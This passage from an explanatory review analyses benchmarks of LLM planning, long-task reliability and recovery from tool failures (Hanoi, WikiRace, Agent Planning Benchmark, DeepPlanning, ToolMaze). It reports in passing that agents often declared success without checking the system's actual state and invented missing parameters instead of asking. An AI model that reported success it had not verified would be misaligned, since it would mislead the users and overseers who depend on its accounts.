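M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1.

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. Researchers can therefore lengthen the task without changing its rules.

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, 25 times on each puzzle size. Each model had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the moves in order. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight and soon fell to almost zero. Near that point, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded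 that reasoning models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

The abruptness of the collapse is weaker evidence than it seems, because success can fall sharply even if reliability per move is constant. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which would then roughly square the success rate. A model that succeeds 90% of the time would fall to 81% with one more disk, then to 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%. DeepSeek R1 scored 18.2% with eight disks and collapsed at nine, where squaring gives about 3%, or on average less than one success in 25 attempts.

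A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the fall in success, though. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate, a model would solve only 73% of five-disk puzzles. The actual results on those puzzles were nearly perfect, so individual moves became less reliable as the puzzle grew.

**Unsolvable puzzles.** Shojaee and colleagues also tested models on River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross in a boat with three seats. Shojaee and colleagues had therefore marked models as failing at puzzles with no solution.

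This objection is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a revised version. They kept their finding that models mostly fail from three pairs onwards. The puzzle with three pairs has a solution, which takes 11 moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. The model reliably moved 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, which took up to 200 moves, but it did worst with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat. With four seats, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, so a larger puzzle just repeats the same pattern more times.

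**Output limits.** Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens. A 64,000-token limit would rule out puzzles with more than about 12 disks, and Shojaee and colleagues also excluded those puzzles. But the solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that accuracy collapses well before the limit, and argues that models cut long answers short before they have to. One model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long.

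The output limit could explain unfinished answers but not wrong moves, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came within the first 50 of the 255 moves. Later experiments also suggest that the limit is not the main cause. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that no model reached a 30,000-token limit on the puzzle. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still had trouble at around eight disks.

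Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they almost always got it right, although he ran few trials. This shows that the models knew a method, or at least remembered a textbook program. It undermines the claim that they cannot solve the puzzle, but doesn't show that they can carry out thousands of moves themselves. Sinha and colleagues likewise attribute the collapse to execution, because the models follow the correct plan for many moves before they go wrong.

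Some critics argued that supplying the Hanoi algorithm in the prompt could not help because the models already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues responded with a less familiar puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which supplying an algorithm didn't help either. However, that algorithm is a trial-and-error search, so the model still had to find the solution. The Hanoi algorithm determines every move, so Hanoi is the better test of execution.

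If execution is the main weakness, checking each step should help. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used separate model calls for each step, discarded replies that showed signs of trouble, and repeated the step until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. *LEAD* (2026) describes a similar way of isolating steps, in which the model sees only the current state, not its earlier moves.

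A small calculation shows why voting is so effective. Suppose that each vote is independently correct with probability p and that all the wrong votes agree with each other. The wrong answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

If p is 99% and k is 3, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 steps, and the system completes the whole puzzle about 34% of the time. If k is 4, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million steps, and success rises to about 99%. The method rarely suits real tasks this well. A Hanoi position contains everything needed to choose the next move, while an agent on a computer network may not know the full state. If the agent has a mistaken belief, its votes could also all be wrong together.

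### Long tasks made of easy steps

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduces Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box between them. The player only has to keep moving in the same direction, so the only difficulty is knowing how many moves to make. The 80 maps have corridors of 5 to 100 squares, each in four orientations. An answer passes only if it has exactly the right number of moves.

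GPT-5, GPT-oss 120B and DeepSeek R1 all did well on short corridors, but their accuracy fell consistently once a solution needed more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues suggest that the models miscount. By the same compounding formula, a model with a small chance w of losing count at each square solves a corridor of length L with probability (1 − w)^L.

GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps on a classical planning problem, which makes it hard to accept Monti and colleagues' view that the decline is a sign of a fundamental limit on planning ahead. The corridor offers no real choices, so it mainly tests counting. Each attempt also had a limit of 32,768 tokens, and the GPT models ran at medium reasoning effort.

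In a second experiment, the model described the map in PDDL and a planner solved it. This improved results only modestly, whereas *Language Model Planners do not Scale, but do Formalizers?* reported perfect accuracy for some models on very large Blocksworld problems. The difference may again come from counting, because if a model miscounts the corridor's length, the planner will solve the wrong puzzle.

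*LongCoT*, by Motwani, Nichols and colleagues, has more varied tasks, with 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each problem has a short question and an answer that a program can check, but solving it requires many interdependent steps and tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. Leading models can manage each step separately, but when *LongCoT* was released, GPT-5.2 solved only 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. Both are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which Li and colleagues tested on business tasks.

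A model can score this low even if it rarely makes a mistake on any single step. On a problem of 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 97.7% of the time would succeed about 10% of the time. But *LongCoT* doesn't supply the plan, so a model may also fail because it chose the wrong steps or lost track of how they depend on each other.

### When longer tasks also have harder choices

In the game WikiRace, a player starts on one Wikipedia page and tries to reach another by clicking links. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) turns the game into a planning test using a fixed copy of 549,232 pages. At each step, the model receives the name of the current page, the target, the pages it has visited and up to 50 links, but not the text of the articles. The model has 30 steps to reach the target, far more than any game requires.

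The difficulty level depends on the shortest route from start to target, which is 3 or 4 clicks for easy games, 5 or 6 for medium and 7 or 8 for hard.

| Model | Easy (200 games) | Medium (150 games) | Hard (100 games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0% | 69.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 95.0% | 66.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.5% | 56.0% | 18.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.0% | 56.7% | 16.0% |
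| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 60.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 50.7% | 10.0% |

Small differences in the last column could be chance, because a score of 16% on 100 games has a standard error of nearly 4 points. The fall from easy to hard is much too large to be chance, and too large to be explained just by having more clicks to get right. If Gemini 3.1 were equally reliable per click in every game, its 96% on routes of 3 or 4 clicks would imply about 92% on routes of 7 or 8. It scored 29%, even though it had enough steps to recover from several wrong turns. Each choice must therefore be harder in the longer games, perhaps because pages that are many clicks away tend to be obscure.

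Knowledge explains part of the difference between models. Ziomek and colleagues asked each model whether one page linked directly to another. For models without reasoning training, accuracy on these questions predicted success in the game fairly well. Most reasoning models did better than their accuracy predicted, and success rates differed by up to 20 percentage points at similar levels of knowledge. Ziomek and colleagues think this gap reflects better planning.

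They also read 18 games each by Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, half of them failures. In this sample, both models usually had a sensible strategy of heading for a broad page with many links and then narrowing down towards the target. After a wrong turn, however, the models often went in loops instead of trying a new route, even though the prompt listed every page they had visited.

WikiRace never closes off a route completely, because every page in the collection is reachable from every other. The player loses only steps. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, studied early choices that are much harder to undo. Their agent answered questions by moving through a network of linked facts that always contained a route to the answer. They compared three ways of choosing the next move:

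- **Greedy choice** takes the move that looks best now.
- **Beam search** keeps several promising routes open but ranks them by the same immediate scores.
- **Lookahead** simulates what would follow each move before choosing one.

As the required route grew longer, greedy choice and beam search lost accuracy quickly, while lookahead declined more slowly. The first two methods often started with a trap, a move that looks good at first but leads to a poor region of the network. To test whether this caused the failures, Wang and colleagues forced the first move. All three methods did equally well after a correct first move and failed after a trap.

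Wang and colleagues also prove that greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose move A looks slightly better than move B, but A leads to a reward of 0 and B to 1,000. A greedy agent always takes A. Beam search fails too if enough worthless moves look better than B, because it discards B before reaching the reward. Looking one step further solves this example, but a later reward would require a longer lookahead.

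These results do not show that reasoning models cannot plan. The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B by default, a small model from 2024, and Wang and colleagues define step-by-step reasoning as greedy choice. A reasoning model can consider later consequences before it acts, as Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 often did in WikiRace.

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called FLARE, which has the agent look ahead before it acts. The agent simulates possible futures, uses their outcomes to score the first move, makes only that move, and then plans again. The researchers report that Llama 8B with FLARE frequently outperformed GPT-4o with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. FLARE depends on predicting what each action will do, which is easy in a network of known facts and much harder on an unfamiliar computer system.

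In the compounding formula, r = 0 for a choice that the agent cannot undo. Suppose an agent has 95% reliability per step on a 32-step task and repairs 90% of its errors. It succeeds about 85% of the time. If it can't undo mistakes on four of those steps, success falls to about 71%, and those four steps account for more of the risk than the other 28 combined.

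## Separating the quality of a plan from its execution

The compounding formula counts each step as right or wrong without recording why, and a final success rate does the same for the whole task. If the traveller has no hotel room, the agent may have cancelled the old one too early, which is bad planning, or entered a date where the service required a number of nights, which is a wrong tool call. The agent may also have done everything correctly, and the hotel's system lost the booking.

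A success is ambiguous too, because an agent with a poor plan can still finish the task if it changes course when it sees the results.

### Scoring plans without carrying them out

The Agent Planning Benchmark, by Sun and colleagues, leaves execution out. The model receives a request, a list of tools and sometimes images or video, and writes down what it would do. No tool runs, and a language model judges the answer. The 4,209 cases cover 22 domains, from spreadsheets to travel, in five settings:

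| Setting | Cases | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic planning | 1,109 | Write the complete plan and its sequence of tool calls |
| Step-wise planning | 900 | Read a partly finished task, including the tools' replies, and give the next one, two or three actions |
| Irrelevant tools | 1,500 | Plan in either way with 2 to 10 useless tools added to the list |
| Broken tool | 300 | Choose the next action after a tool fails |
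| Unsolvable tasks | 400 | Recognise that no plan can work, and refuse |

The tasks come from five existing datasets and from real use of an online agent platform. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made many of them longer and harder. At least two of the researchers checked each of the 1,109 holistic tasks, whose solutions average about 12 steps.

The judge passes a plan only if it is logically sound, could be carried out and meets the whole request. It also looks for six types of error, and one plan can contain several. The percentages below are shares of all holistic plans:

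| Error type | Example in the traveller's case | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood goal | Plans a new trip instead of changing the old one | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Incomplete plan | Never notifies the colleague | 2.9% | 4.5% | 33.5% |
| Broken constraint | Picks a hotel above the stated price limit | 16.4% | 24.4% | 43.7% |
| Logic error | Messages the colleague before the arrival time is known | 6.3% | 11.4% | 36.4% |
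| Tool misuse | Gives the hotel service a date instead of a number of nights | 2.3% | 3.2% | 15.2% |
| Hallucination | Relies on a refund tool that doesn't exist | 3.8% | 5.3% | 9.3% |

All three models failed most often by breaking a constraint. GPT-4o also left out part of the task in a third of its plans. GPT-5 rarely did, but it still broke a constraint in one plan out of six. A success rate alone would show that GPT-5 is better, but not how often it makes each kind of mistake.

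### Whole plans and next actions

All 12 models that Sun and colleagues tested did worse at holistic planning than at step-wise planning. These are the correctness rates for six of them:

| Model | Holistic | Step-wise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.8% | 60.2% |
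| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% |

Even if the holistic set contains harder tasks, they can't fully explain the gap between the two settings. When Sun and colleagues compared the settings on the same 300 underlying samples, the gap within models remained.

However, this doesn't show that an agent would do better on a whole task by choosing one action at a time. A holistic case requires about 12 steps and a step-wise case at most three, so a model tested step-wise never has to complete a whole task.

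The marking also differs. In the step-wise setting, the judge must treat any potential error as an error and reject vague parameters. In the holistic setting, a model may describe a value in words, such as "the list returned by step 1", and the judge assesses whether the plan would work. If GPT-5's 77.4% were its reliability over three consecutive actions, it would get a 12-step plan right about 36% of the time (0.774^4). It scored 74.5%, so the two columns are not on the same scale.

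Comparisons within the step-wise setting are better evidence because the scoring stays the same. Every model's correctness fell as the number of actions it had to predict rose from one to two to three. Planning further ahead without feedback is harder, as the compounding formula suggests.

### Irrelevant tools and impossible tasks

The irrelevant tools seem related to the task. For a flight-booking request, they might display a seat map or download the airline's logo. Sun and colleagues added them to 150 holistic and 150 step-wise tasks, in five different quantities.

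GPT-5's correctness fell by 22 points in holistic planning, from 77.3% to 55.4%, but by only 6.7 points in step-wise planning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 12.3 points in holistic planning and 0.9 points in step-wise planning. According to Sun and colleagues, the drops differ because a long plan gives the model more chances to pick a wrong tool, and one wrong pick can spoil the steps that depend on it.

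Part of the loss comes from a rule that the judge must fail any plan that uses an irrelevant tool, even if the extra call would do no harm. GPT-5 used such tools 115 times in its 750 holistic plans. Even if each use had spoiled a different plan that was otherwise correct, the rule would account for only about 15 of the 22 points, so the longer list of tools seems to have made the rest of GPT-5's planning worse too.

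For the unsolvable tasks, Sun and colleagues took 100 solvable ones and made each impossible in four ways. They added conflicting requirements, such as a mandatory check by a service that is offline. They made the request depend on information the model couldn't have, such as a restaurant discussed in a meeting that morning. They removed a tool the task needed, or they removed the image. The table shows how often each model correctly refused:

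| Reason the task is impossible | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting requirements | 80% | 65% | 72% | 78% |
| Missing information | 40% | 43% | 19% | 39% |
| Missing tool | 75% | 65% | 16% | 30% |
| Missing image | 89% | 16% | 53% | 64% |

A model that plans well may still fail to notice when planning is pointless. Gemini 3 Pro wrote far better plans than GPT-4o but was much less likely to notice that the image was missing. All four models did much better when the request contained a contradiction than when they had to notice that a fact was absent, although a clarifying question also counted as a correct response in that case.

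The refusal rates may be too low. The standard holistic prompt tells the model to assume that the tools can fully solve the request. If the prompt for the unsolvable tasks kept that line, a model had to disobey it to pass.

### How far to trust the judge

The judge is Gemini 3 Pro, which is also one of the 12 models under test. Sun and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 720 answers and found 92.2% agreement. When it erred, it was usually too lenient. The published precision and recall imply that it passed about 14% of the answers that people had rejected and failed about 3% of those they had accepted.

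The judge's agreement with people fell to 80.8% when it had no reference answer. Relying on a reference could put unusual solutions at a disadvantage, but the effect seems small. The judge agreed with people on 50 of 54 correct answers that differed from the reference (92.6%) and on 98.1% of those that followed it.

The judge did not clearly favour its own work. It rated Gemini 3 Pro's answers correct 3.3 percentage points more often than people did, compared with 6.7 points more often for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7 points less often for GPT-5. These figures are rough because there were only about 60 answers per model, but they are as large as the gaps between the best models. Gemini 3 Pro's 2.7-point lead over GPT-5 in step-wise planning could therefore come entirely from the judge, though the 55-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o in holistic planning is too large to be explained that way.

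### Do better plans lead to better results?

A judge's approval matters only if the plans it prefers also work better in practice. Sun and colleagues tested this on 200 tasks from ToolSandbox and 200 from τ²-bench, a successor to *τ-bench*. In both benchmarks, an agent executes tool calls in a simulated environment.

Each model did the tasks without a plan, with a plan it had written beforehand, and with a revised version of that plan. Gemini 3 Pro criticised the first plan using the six error types, and the model being tested then rewrote it once. ToolSandbox scores how closely the agent's actions match the expected course, and τ²-bench gives a reward for completing the task, shown here as a percentage.

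| Test | Model | No plan | First plan | Revised plan | Plans judged correct, first → revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 61.5% → 84.5% |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 | 75.5% → 88.0% |
| ToolSandbox | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 81.5% → 92.0% |
| τ²-bench | GPT-4o | 54 | 56 | 63 | 35.0% → 65.5% |
| τ²-bench | Qwen3-VL-235B | 47 | 58 | 61 | 32.5% → 62.5% |
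| τ²-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57 | 62 | 69 | 43.0% → 83.5% |

Revised plans led to better execution in all six comparisons, so the judge's criticisms identify faults that affect execution. But execution improved much less than plan correctness. On τ²-bench, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans that the judge accepted almost doubled, while the model's reward rose by 7 points.

A bad plan often doesn't ruin the attempt, because the agent can see what the tools return and depart from the plan. On τ²-bench, a judge accepted only 35% of GPT-4o's first plans, yet the agent earned 56% of the possible reward, so at least 21 percentage points came from tasks whose plan the judge had rejected.

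The experiment also gave the revised plans an advantage. The critic saw a hidden reference solution or the conditions for success. It was told not to reveal them, but even pointing out that a plan omits a check of the fare rules is a useful hint. A comparison with a critic that had no access to the answers would have shown how much of the improvement came from such hints.

In a separate experiment, six open-weight models criticised and revised their own holistic plans. When their prompt defined the six error types, correctness rose by 13 to 29 points. Without the definitions, results ranged from a 5-point loss to a 7-point gain. The improvement with definitions looks more encouraging than the earlier experiments that Göbel and colleagues summarised, in which self-criticism brought no improvement. However, the models may partly have learned what the judge checks for, because the definitions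 are also its marking criteria. In step-wise planning, self-criticism usually made the answers worse because the models abandoned good actions.

### Limits that apply to the whole plan

Some mistakes are invisible in any single step. Suppose the traveller has €300 for a flight, the journey from the airport and a hotel. An agent that takes the cheapest option at each step makes the choices in the middle column:

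| Choice | Cheapest at each step | Within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | Late evening, €120 | Afternoon, €150 |
| From the airport | Taxi, €70 (the last train has gone) | Train, €20 |
| Hotel | €130 | €130 |
| Total | €320 | €300 |

The more expensive flight makes the whole trip cheaper once the taxi fare is included. A judge that looks only at the next action would probably approve the €120 flight, and an agent that books as it goes may discover the taxi fare only after it has paid for the flight. To avoid this mistake, the agent has to work out the total cost before it books anything.

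The *DeepPlanning* benchmark (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests planning under such limits with 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. In the travel tasks, the agent searches a database of trains, hotels, restaurants and sights and writes a minute-by-minute itinerary with costs. In the shopping tasks, it fills a basket at the lowest total price, which can require choosing a more expensive item to qualify for a coupon. The agent can discover some limits only while searching, such as a museum being closed on the planned day.

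Code checks the results, although a language model first converts each itinerary into a fixed format and could introduce errors of its own. An itinerary counts as fully correct if it passes 21 feasibility checks, grouped into eight categories, and meets all the traveller's personal requirements. A basket must contain exactly the right products. The table gives results with reasoning turned on, averaged over four runs:

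| Model | Travel: feasibility categories passed | Travel: all personal requirements met | Travel: fully correct | Shopping: right products found | Shopping: fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 83.3% | 35.0% | 84.8% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.3% | 70.9% | 22.7% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 65.9% | 18.9% | 80.4% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.4% | 25.1% | 0.7% | 78.0% | 45.8% |

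The gap between partial and full scores is weak evidence alone for the conclusion Zhang and colleagues draw from it, that agents struggle to combine correct pieces into a coherent whole. Ordinary compounding of failures on separate requirements is enough to explain the low full scores. If GPT-5.2 passed each of the eight feasibility categories 88.5% of the time, independently of the others, and met the personal requirements 83.3% of the time, it would get everything right in about 31% of cases (0.885^8 × 0.833). Its actual score was slightly better, at 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 did about twice as well as the same calculation predicts.

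The failures give more support to their view. Zhang and colleagues annotated 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5, each of which could contain several errors. They counted 153 failures to satisfy the whole plan's demands, such as overlapping activities or a missed coupon combination. In another 107 cases, the agent overlooked an unstated limit, for example by booking four people on a flight with two seats left. It also sometimes found the right price but wrote down a different one, which is a failure of record-keeping more than of planning.

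Reasoning helped most where the parts of the plan depended heavily on each other. Turning it off cut the share of itineraries Claude Opus 4.5 got fully right from 22.7% to 6.7%, but barely changed its shopping score. Thorough searching also seems to matter, since GPT-5.2 made about 224 tool calls per itinerary.

The form of the request can also affect the score. *Can LLMs Truly Plan?* (Jung, Lim et al., 2025) tested models on 204 travel-planning scenarios and found that most planned more accurately when the information had a mathematical structure. The language of the request made little difference.

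### Failures that recur across tests

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and sorts the failures they report into six groups. Three concern a single agent's ability: wrong tool calls, plans that break constraints, and performance that declines as a task gets longer. The others are poor coordination between agents, unsafe actions, and flaws in the tests.

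One of the reviewed papers found that models tend to invent a missing parameter instead of asking for it, much as they failed to refuse tasks with missing information in the results above. On TravelPlanner, an earlier test of planning multi-day trips, GPT-4 met most constraints individually but produced a fully valid plan only 0.6% of the time. A later reasoning model reached about 10%, and the best system with external checking programs reached about 65%. In long web tasks, agents lost track of the goal and went in loops, as they did in WikiRace.

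The review is better evidence that these failures recur than of how common they are now. Albayaydh and colleagues excluded papers that reported success rates without analysing errors, did not independently verify the figures, and drew many of them from older models. They had five or six papers on each of the three single-agent groups, but only two each on coordination and safety. Albayaydh and colleagues also report real progress in choosing a tool for a single request, in short web tasks and in well-specified programming.

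Tests of written plans can't detect whether an agent will check the results of its actions. *TRACE* divides agent failures into failures of planning and acting, monitoring progress, and evaluating the outcome, and finds that certain patterns recur across benchmarks and model families. Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* reports that the strongest predictor of failure was incorrect verification, with agents declaring success without checking the actual state of the system. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that most failed attempts at business tasks ended cleanly. An agent that doesn't check whether the hotel booking went through won't know to change its plan if the booking failed.

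## Revising a plan after something fails

If the hotel service fails after the agent has moved the traveller's flight, the rest of the original plan no longer works. Evaluators deliberately cause such problems by making a tool fail, blocking a route or changing the conditions halfway through, and then check whether the agent still reaches the goal.

### The stages of replanning

To recover, the agent has to notice that something went wrong, locate the fault, choose a response and finish the task.

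An explicit failure, which produces an error code or a timeout, is easy to notice. An implicit failure is harder to notice because the tool's reply has the correct format but the wrong content. For example, the hotel service might confirm a room at −€50 a night. The agent receives no error, so it has to judge whether the reply makes sense.

Locating the fault means working out which step caused the failure and which earlier results are still valid. If the agent tells the colleague to be at the airport at 25:70, the messaging tool is fine and the agent should check the flight search.

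The right response depends on the fault. If the fault is temporary, the agent should call the tool again. If the call contained a wrong value, the agent should correct it. If the tool is permanently unavailable, the agent should look for another way to do the task, or stop and tell the user if there isn't one. Retrying can do harm, though. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) points out that a timeout doesn't prove that the operation failed, so an agent that repeats a timed-out booking may buy two flights.

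After that, the agent still has to complete the remaining steps. If n, l, c and f are the chances of getting through noticing, locating, choosing and finishing, each given success at the stage before, then

P(recovery and completion) = n × l × c × f.

If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each stage right, it succeeds overall about 66% of the time. If its chance of noticing the failure drops to 30% and the other stages stay at 90%, it succeeds about 22% of the time.

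### How ToolMaze makes tools fail

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that varies the fault separately from the available ways around it. It has 270 simulated tools, modelled on real services for travel, finance, shopping, office work, smart homes and general use. Each tool always returns the same output for the same input.

The 400 base tasks are dependency graphs. Each point in the graph is a tool call, and an arrow leads from it to every call that uses its output. A language model assembled each graph from the tools, and a program listed every valid route through it. A model then wrote a user's request to fit the graph. Another model tried to reconstruct the graph from the request alone, and Zhu and colleagues discarded the task if the two graphs differed.

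There are 100 tasks at each of four levels:

| Level | Ways around a failed tool | Average tool calls | Average valid routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; the tools form a single chain | 5.3 | 1 |
| 2 | Another tool, or a short series of tools, can replace one step | 5.8 | 2 |
| 3 | A different chain of tools can replace a whole chain | 6.7 | 2 |
| 4 | Several replaceable steps or chains in the same task | 11.0 | 6 |

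Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of failure, which makes 2,000 test cases:

| | Temporary (first call only) | Permanent (every call) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "Service temporarily unavailable" | "Tool permanently removed" |
| Implicit | One reply with a negative price | Negative prices every time |

If two tools can do the same job, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first and the other keeps working, so an agent can't avoid the fault by luck. This makes recovery easier than in real use, where the backup may fail too.

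Zhu and colleagues meant the implicit failures to be detectable, so they told the model that wrote the false replies to make the errors obvious to common sense, such as returning the weather for the wrong city or confirming a booking without a booking number. Real implicit failures can be much harder to spot. For example, a day-old room price looks exactly like a current one.

### Recovery rate and recovery cost

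The success rate counts completed tasks. For a level 1 task with a permanent fault, where no other route exists, success means stopping and reporting the problem. Zhu and colleagues add a recovery rate:

recovery rate = runs in which the agent met the fault and recovered ÷ runs in which it met the fault.

An agent can recover from a fault and then fail the task for another reason. On level 4 tasks with a temporary explicit failure, DeepSeek V4 Pro recovered 79% of the time but completed only 48% of the tasks. It completed 49% of the same tasks when there was no fault, so the rest of the task was the main obstacle.

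Recovery cost measures wasted effort. Let c be the number of tool calls the agent makes from the first faulty reply to the end, and c* the smallest number that would have been enough. Let s be 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. The cost of one run is

1 − s × c* / max(c, c*).

If an agent finishes in 8 calls when 5 would have been enough, the penalty is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. A perfect recovery has a penalty of 0, and a failed task has a penalty of 1 regardless of how many calls the agent made.

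The average cost counts runs in which the agent never reached the fault as 0, so a low average doesn't necessarily mean that the agent adapted efficiently. For permanent implicit failures, Qwen3.5-397B has a lower average cost than GLM-5.1 (0.69 versus 0.89), largely because more of its runs went wrong before the fault appeared. The formula implies that at most 71% of Qwen's runs reached the fault, compared with at least 89% of GLM's. Qwen completed only 2.25% of these tasks, while GLM-5.1 completed 8.5%.

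### What happened when the tools failed

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models with up to 25 steps per attempt. They ran the faulty tasks twice, first with a standard prompt and then with a prompt that warned about tool failures. In the table, the success rate before each arrow is without the warning and the one after it is with the warning:

| Model | No fault | Explicit, temporary | Explicit, permanent | Implicit, temporary | Implicit, permanent |
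|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% → 75.5% | 27% → 39.5% | 5.75% → 27.75% | 6% → 25.25% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75% | 60% → 66.25% | 32.5% → 37% | 8% → 14.75% | 8.5% → 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25% | 59.75% → 65.25% | 30% → 42.5% | 6.75% → 43.25% | 9% → 34% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.75% | 68% → 71.25% | 34.75% → 46.75% | 12% → 25.5% | 9.75% → 19.75% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% → 44.25% | 22.75% → 25.25% | 9.5% → 9.25% | 7.25% → 9% |
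| Qwen3.5-397B | 42% | 42.25% → 48.75% | 18.75% → 24% | 3.25% → 9.5% | 2.25% → 6% |

The fault-free scores reported with the two sets of runs differ by up to 3.5 points for the same model, so small differences here mean little.

Comparing the columns helps to separate the stages, because the remedy for a temporary fault is to call the tool again, whether the fault is explicit or implicit. DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate fell very little when the fault was explicit, so it clearly can retry and carry on. When the fault was implicit, its success rate without the warning fell to 12%. Most of that loss must come from failing to notice the false reply or to see that another call might correct it.

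A model may notice a failure without revising its plan. In one example that Zhu and colleagues describe, a model recognised that a date-conversion tool was returning corrupted data but still moved on to the next tool. Someone who read only the score would conclude that the model hadn't detected the problem, even though its reasoning showed that it had.

A permanent explicit failure is as easy to notice as a temporary one, but a retry won't fix it. Without the warning, success rates were 14 to 33 points lower for permanent explicit failures than for temporary ones. This drop comes from the later stages, where the agent has to choose another route or stop, and then finish.

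On average, the models recovered best at level 2, although level 1 tasks are slightly shorter. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the substitute tool, which gives the agent a simple way around the fault. Substitutes may also raise the score without the agent noticing the fault. For example, an agent that routinely consults two price services could end up with a correct price even if one service is wrong.

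### What a warning changes

The warning says that tools may fail, that the model should check whether each reply is coherent, and that other combinations of tools might work. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 75.5% of tasks that included a temporary explicit failure, compared with 49% without it and 77% when there were no faults. A few sentences of advice can't have taught Claude how to repeat a call, so it already had the ability but often failed to use it without the warning.

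The same reasoning applies to part of the loss from implicit failures. With a warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on temporary implicit failures rose from 6.75% to 43.25%, so it can detect many false replies when it looks for them. The score without the warning depends as much on whether the model looks for false replies as on whether it can detect them. Zhu and colleagues interpret the improvement as a sign that the models lack awareness of anomalies unless warned, and this seems right.

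Even with the warning, Gemini scored 28 points lower than it did without faults. The experiment can't show whether the model failed to recognise the other false replies or stopped checking as the task went on. Researchers could test this directly by showing it each reply alone and asking whether anything is wrong.

The prompt also instructs the model to stop and report if no available tool or approach can complete a required step. The standard prompt never mentions this possibility and requires the model to complete every part of the task. On level 1 tasks with permanent failures, the model can succeed only by stopping, so this instruction partly explains how those tasks are scored.

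The results by level show how much this matters. These are success rates for permanent explicit failures:

| Model | Level 1, where the agent should stop | Levels 2 to 4, where another route exists |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no warning | 9% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warning | 60% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no warning | 6% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warning | 21% | 46% |

Gemini's improvement on this kind of failure came entirely from stopping, not from finding another route, whereas Claude improved at both. GPT-5.5 may have become too ready to give up. With the warning, it recovered from 86% of the permanent explicit failures it met at level 1, but its recovery rate at level 3 fell from 11% to 5%.

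A company that deploys an agent with an ordinary prompt should expect roughly the lower scores. Someone planning a harmful operation can easily add a warning to the prompt, so safety evaluators should give more weight to the higher scores.

### Whether recovery improves with model size

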